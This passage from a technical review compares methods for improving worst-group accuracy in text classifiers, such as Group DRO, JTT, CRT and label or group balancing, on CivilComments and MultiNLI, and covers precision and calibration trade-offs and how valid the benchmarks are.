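| Group DRO | 72.5% | Bell and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
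| JTT | 51.0% | Yang and colleagues | No | No |
| JTT | 64.3% | Yang and colleagues | No | Yes |
| JTT | 67.8% | Idrissi and colleagues | No | Yes |

For Group DRO, most of the gap comes from model selection. Adding validation groups raises its score in SubpopBench by 8.0 points, and adding training groups raises it by another 1.1. The 70.0% in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also comes from training with known groups. All the results with known training groups lie within 3 points of each other, which is about how much results on MultiNLI differ by chance.

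JTT scores 51.0% in Yang and colleagues' main results and 69.3% in the CHORD comparison. Group labels in the validation set account for 13.3 points of this 18.3-point gap, and the other 5 could come from tuning, chance or the data. JTT's results are also unusually unstable without group labels. In their comparison of encoders, Yang and colleagues report 69.6% for JTT with BERT, using the same selection rule that gave 51.0%.

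Papers also use different versions of the dataset. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that some keep the eight identities separate, while others form four groups from the label and whether a comment mentions any of the identities. The four-group version tends to give higher scores, just as 16 groups gave higher scores than 72.

SubpopBench also seems to leave out the comments that mention no identity. Idrissi and colleagues count 269,038 training comments, of which 108,121 mention at least one of the eight identities. SubpopBench has 148,304 training examples, which would fit if it counts a comment once for each identity mentioned. Its share of toxic comments is then 17.5% instead of 11.3%, which makes the labels less imbalanced and would explain why ordinary training has an average accuracy of 85.4% in SubpopBench but about 92% in most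 other papers.

### Worst-group accuracy, precision and calibration

A method that improves worst-group accuracy can make a classifier worse in other ways. It can lower precision, the share of texts given a label that really have it. Yang and colleagues report precision for the label where it is lowest, which on CivilComments is "toxic". The method can also raise expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident the classifier is and how often it is right.

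| Group labels | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary training | 85.4% | 63.7% | 57.8% | 8.1% |
| Known | Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| Known | CRT | 83.8% | 71.1% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| None | Ordinary training | 85.4% | 63.2% | 57.6% | 7.8% |
| None | Group DRO | 81.2% | 61.5% | 48.6% | 15.7% |

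When the groups are known, Group DRO has 6.9 points higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training but 8.2 points lower precision. Judging by the average and class-balanced accuracies, if 175 of 1,000 comments were toxic, ordinary training would catch about 122 of them and wrongly flag about 93 harmless comments. Group DRO would catch about 135 and wrongly flag about 142. A website that automatically removes flagged comments would therefore remove about 50 more harmless comments with Group DRO to catch about 13 more toxic ones.

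Without group labels, Group DRO is worse than ordinary training on all four measures, so that comparison shows no trade-off at all.

Reweighting is a likely reason for the higher calibration error. If training gives toxic and harmless comments equal total weight, it multiplies the odds of "toxic" by $825/175 = 4.7$. A comment with a 20% chance of being toxic then gets a probability of about 54%. Group DRO also shifts weight toward the rare label when that label's loss is high, though it does not fix its weights this way.

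Yang and colleagues call the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision fundamental, and find the two negatively correlated across their trained models. But the size of the trade-off varies between methods. CRT matches Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments with precision 3.9 points higher, while Learning from Failure does badly on both measures. On MultiNLI, Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 9.2 points, while precision falls by only 1.3 points, calibration error rises by only 1.7 points, and average accuracy does not fall.

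### The case for simple balancing

Idrissi and colleagues argue that uneven numbers of examples across labels and groups explain much of the problem in these benchmarks. In CivilComments, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. In MultiNLI, contradictions make up 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word and 30.0% of those without. Balancing the groups removes both associations, so Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with JTT and Group DRO.

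| Method | Groups used in training | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 61.3% ± 2.0 | 67.6% ± 1.2 |
| JTT | No | 67.8% ± 1.6 | 67.5% ± 1.9 |
| Subsampling by label | No | 51.2% ± 3.0 | 64.9% ± 1.4 |
| Reweighting by label | No | 67.5% ± 0.6 | 68.0% ± 1.9 |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 71.8% ± 1.4 | 68.9% ± 0.8 |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 72.0% ± 1.9 | 69.6% ± 1.0 |
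| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% ± 1.2 | 78.0% ± 0.7 |

On CivilComments, reweighting by label does as well as JTT, and reweighting by group does at least as well as Group DRO. Label imbalance alone accounts for 6.2 of the 10.7 points that group reweighting gains. This agrees with the earlier result that label balancing achieves most of Group DRO's gain on this dataset.

Subsampling by group trains on only 19% of CivilComments (four groups of 12,731 comments each) and 4.4% of MultiNLI (six groups of 1,521 pairs each). Yet on MultiNLI it does about as well as ordinary training on the full dataset. Each pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for Group DRO, and subsampling was the only method that hardly depended on early stopping and other regularization. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or the other methods fail to make good use of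 the extra data.

Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI is the main exception, and it is consistent across teams. Sagawa and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy with known groups at 77.7%, Yang and colleagues at 76.0%, and Bell and colleagues at 75.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, and reweighting draws an entailment pair with negation 44 times as often as one without. Group DRO, by contrast, can stop raising a group's weight once the classifier has learned that group.

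### Balancing during long training

The good results for balancing depend on when training stops. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose the stopping point, and in their plots, worst-group accuracy peaks early and then falls for both kinds of reweighting. Tuning also mattered, since worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% among their five best hyperparameter settings for reweighting by label on CivilComments.

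LaBonte and colleagues trained without early stopping, until the networks had nearly fitted the training data. On CivilComments and on celebrity photographs, balancing the labels by resampling or by weighting the loss made worst-group accuracy collapse during training, and it ended no higher than without balancing. In the four-group version of CivilComments, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, so resampling repeats each toxic comment about eight times as often as each harmless one. LaBonte and colleagues believe the network memorizes the toxic comments instead of learning features that carry over to new ones.

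This also weakens an assumption behind JTT, which stops training its first model early so that the model's errors will fall on minority examples. LaBonte and colleagues say that resampling by label caused an earlier puzzling result, in which worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. A method that relies on how errors change during training therefore also depends on how the labels are balanced.

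Subsampling avoids the repetition, but its effects vary. LaBonte and colleagues found that it does harm when the common label contains a small minority group, because discarding examples at random shrinks that group further. In Waterbirds, it removes many of the few land birds photographed over water. Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsampling by label, partly because it might remove the worst group entirely. That reason doesn't apply to the broad groups in CivilComments, where balancing the labels keeps 13% of the harmless comments, including more than 11,000 that mention an identity.

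LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise called mixture balancing. A developer first discards examples of the common label until its ratio to the rare label falls to a chosen value, then resamples to balance the labels. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3 to 1 keeps about 38% of the harmless comments, and each toxic comment is then sampled three times as often as each remaining harmless one, instead of eight times. Worst-group accuracy reached 77.6%, higher than with any of the three simpler balancing methods. Choosing the ratio by worst-class accuracy led to the same value as choosing it by worst-group accuracy, so group labels weren't needed for the choice. The score can't be compared with those near 70% on 16 groups, but like the result for SqrtReWeight, it suggests that a partial correction works better than a full one.

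LaBonte and colleagues found that the effect of model size on worst-group accuracy depends on how the labels are balanced. They tested five sizes of BERT and several sizes of image networks, from 3.4 to 101 million parameters. When labels were suitably balanced, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy. When labels were unbalanced or balanced in an unsuitable way, accuracy stayed flat or fell as networks grew, most severely on CivilComments. Larger versions of BERT did much better on MultiNLI, where the labels are already balanced. All these networks are small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in large language models.

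### Do the benchmarks agree?

Bell and colleagues started from a practical problem. In the SubpopBench results, DFR is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset. If benchmarks disagree this much, averaging their scores may not tell a developer which method to use. They therefore propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

1. Ordinary training must fail on some groups. They measure the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
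2. The benchmark must separate good methods from bad ones. They measure the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. It must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones, which they call convergent validity.

The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use $K$, which expresses how much harder a shortcut makes the task for a given model:

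$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X_w$ and $Y_w$ are the texts and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a model trained normally, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same model trained with reweighting by group. $K$ is positive if reweighting makes the correct labels more probable. Unlike mutual information, $K$ depends on whether the model can learn the shortcut and how hard the real task is.

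The published values are probably averages per example, given their size. If so, $K$ is the difference between the two models' average losses on the worst group. In the film review example, if reweighting turned the marker-only classifier into the content classifier, $K$ would be $2.996 - 0.500 = 2.50$.

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues correlate the methods' scores on one benchmark with their scores on each of the others. The agreement score is the slope of the decline in correlation as the difference in $K$ grows, so a score of 0.30 means that the correlation drops by 0.30 for each unit of difference.

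| Benchmark | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement score | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| CivilComments | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| ImageNetBG (photographs) | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

CivilComments meets all three criteria, while MultiNLI meets the first two but fails the agreement test. The values of $K$ are consistent with this. In the worst group, reweighting makes the correct label about 2.7 times as probable on CivilComments but slightly less probable on MultiNLI. Bell and colleagues object only to using MultiNLI as a test of debiasing, not to MultiNLI as an inference dataset.

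The case against MultiNLI is weaker than the table suggests. $K$ depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues state that values from BERT can't be compared with values from an image network. MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks in the study, so their agreement scores depend on such comparisons. Yang and colleagues give results with known groups for 19 methods. Across these methods, worst-group accuracies on the two text benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.3, but 19 methods are too few to distinguish weak agreement from none.

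A low $K$ may also reflect the use of reweighting more than the shortcut itself, since reweighting helps little on MultiNLI but Group DRO helps a lot. Bell and colleagues found that replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave nearly the same values of $K$ across all their benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.97. Even with a correlation that high, the two methods could give different values on one dataset. Bell and colleagues did not include MultiNLI when they checked other learning rates and batch sizes.

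The second criterion also has a problem. Bell and colleagues warn that a few outliers can inflate a standard deviation. On MultiNLI, the spread across methods is 10.9 points in their results but only 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues' results, so a few failed runs may account for much of the larger spread.

Across all the benchmarks, CRT, reweighting, resampling and Group DRO had high worst-group accuracy with little variation. But for many of the methods with little variation, the benchmark's $K$ explained a large share of that variation, so their accuracy still depended on the benchmark.

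For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend computing $K$ and choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest value. This beat the usual approach of choosing the method with the best average by 0.2 to 2.2 points on six of eight test datasets. They couldn't try it on CivilComments because no other valid text benchmark was available. Resampling had a higher average than Group DRO across only the valid benchmarks, but the two tied at 72.5% on CivilComments.
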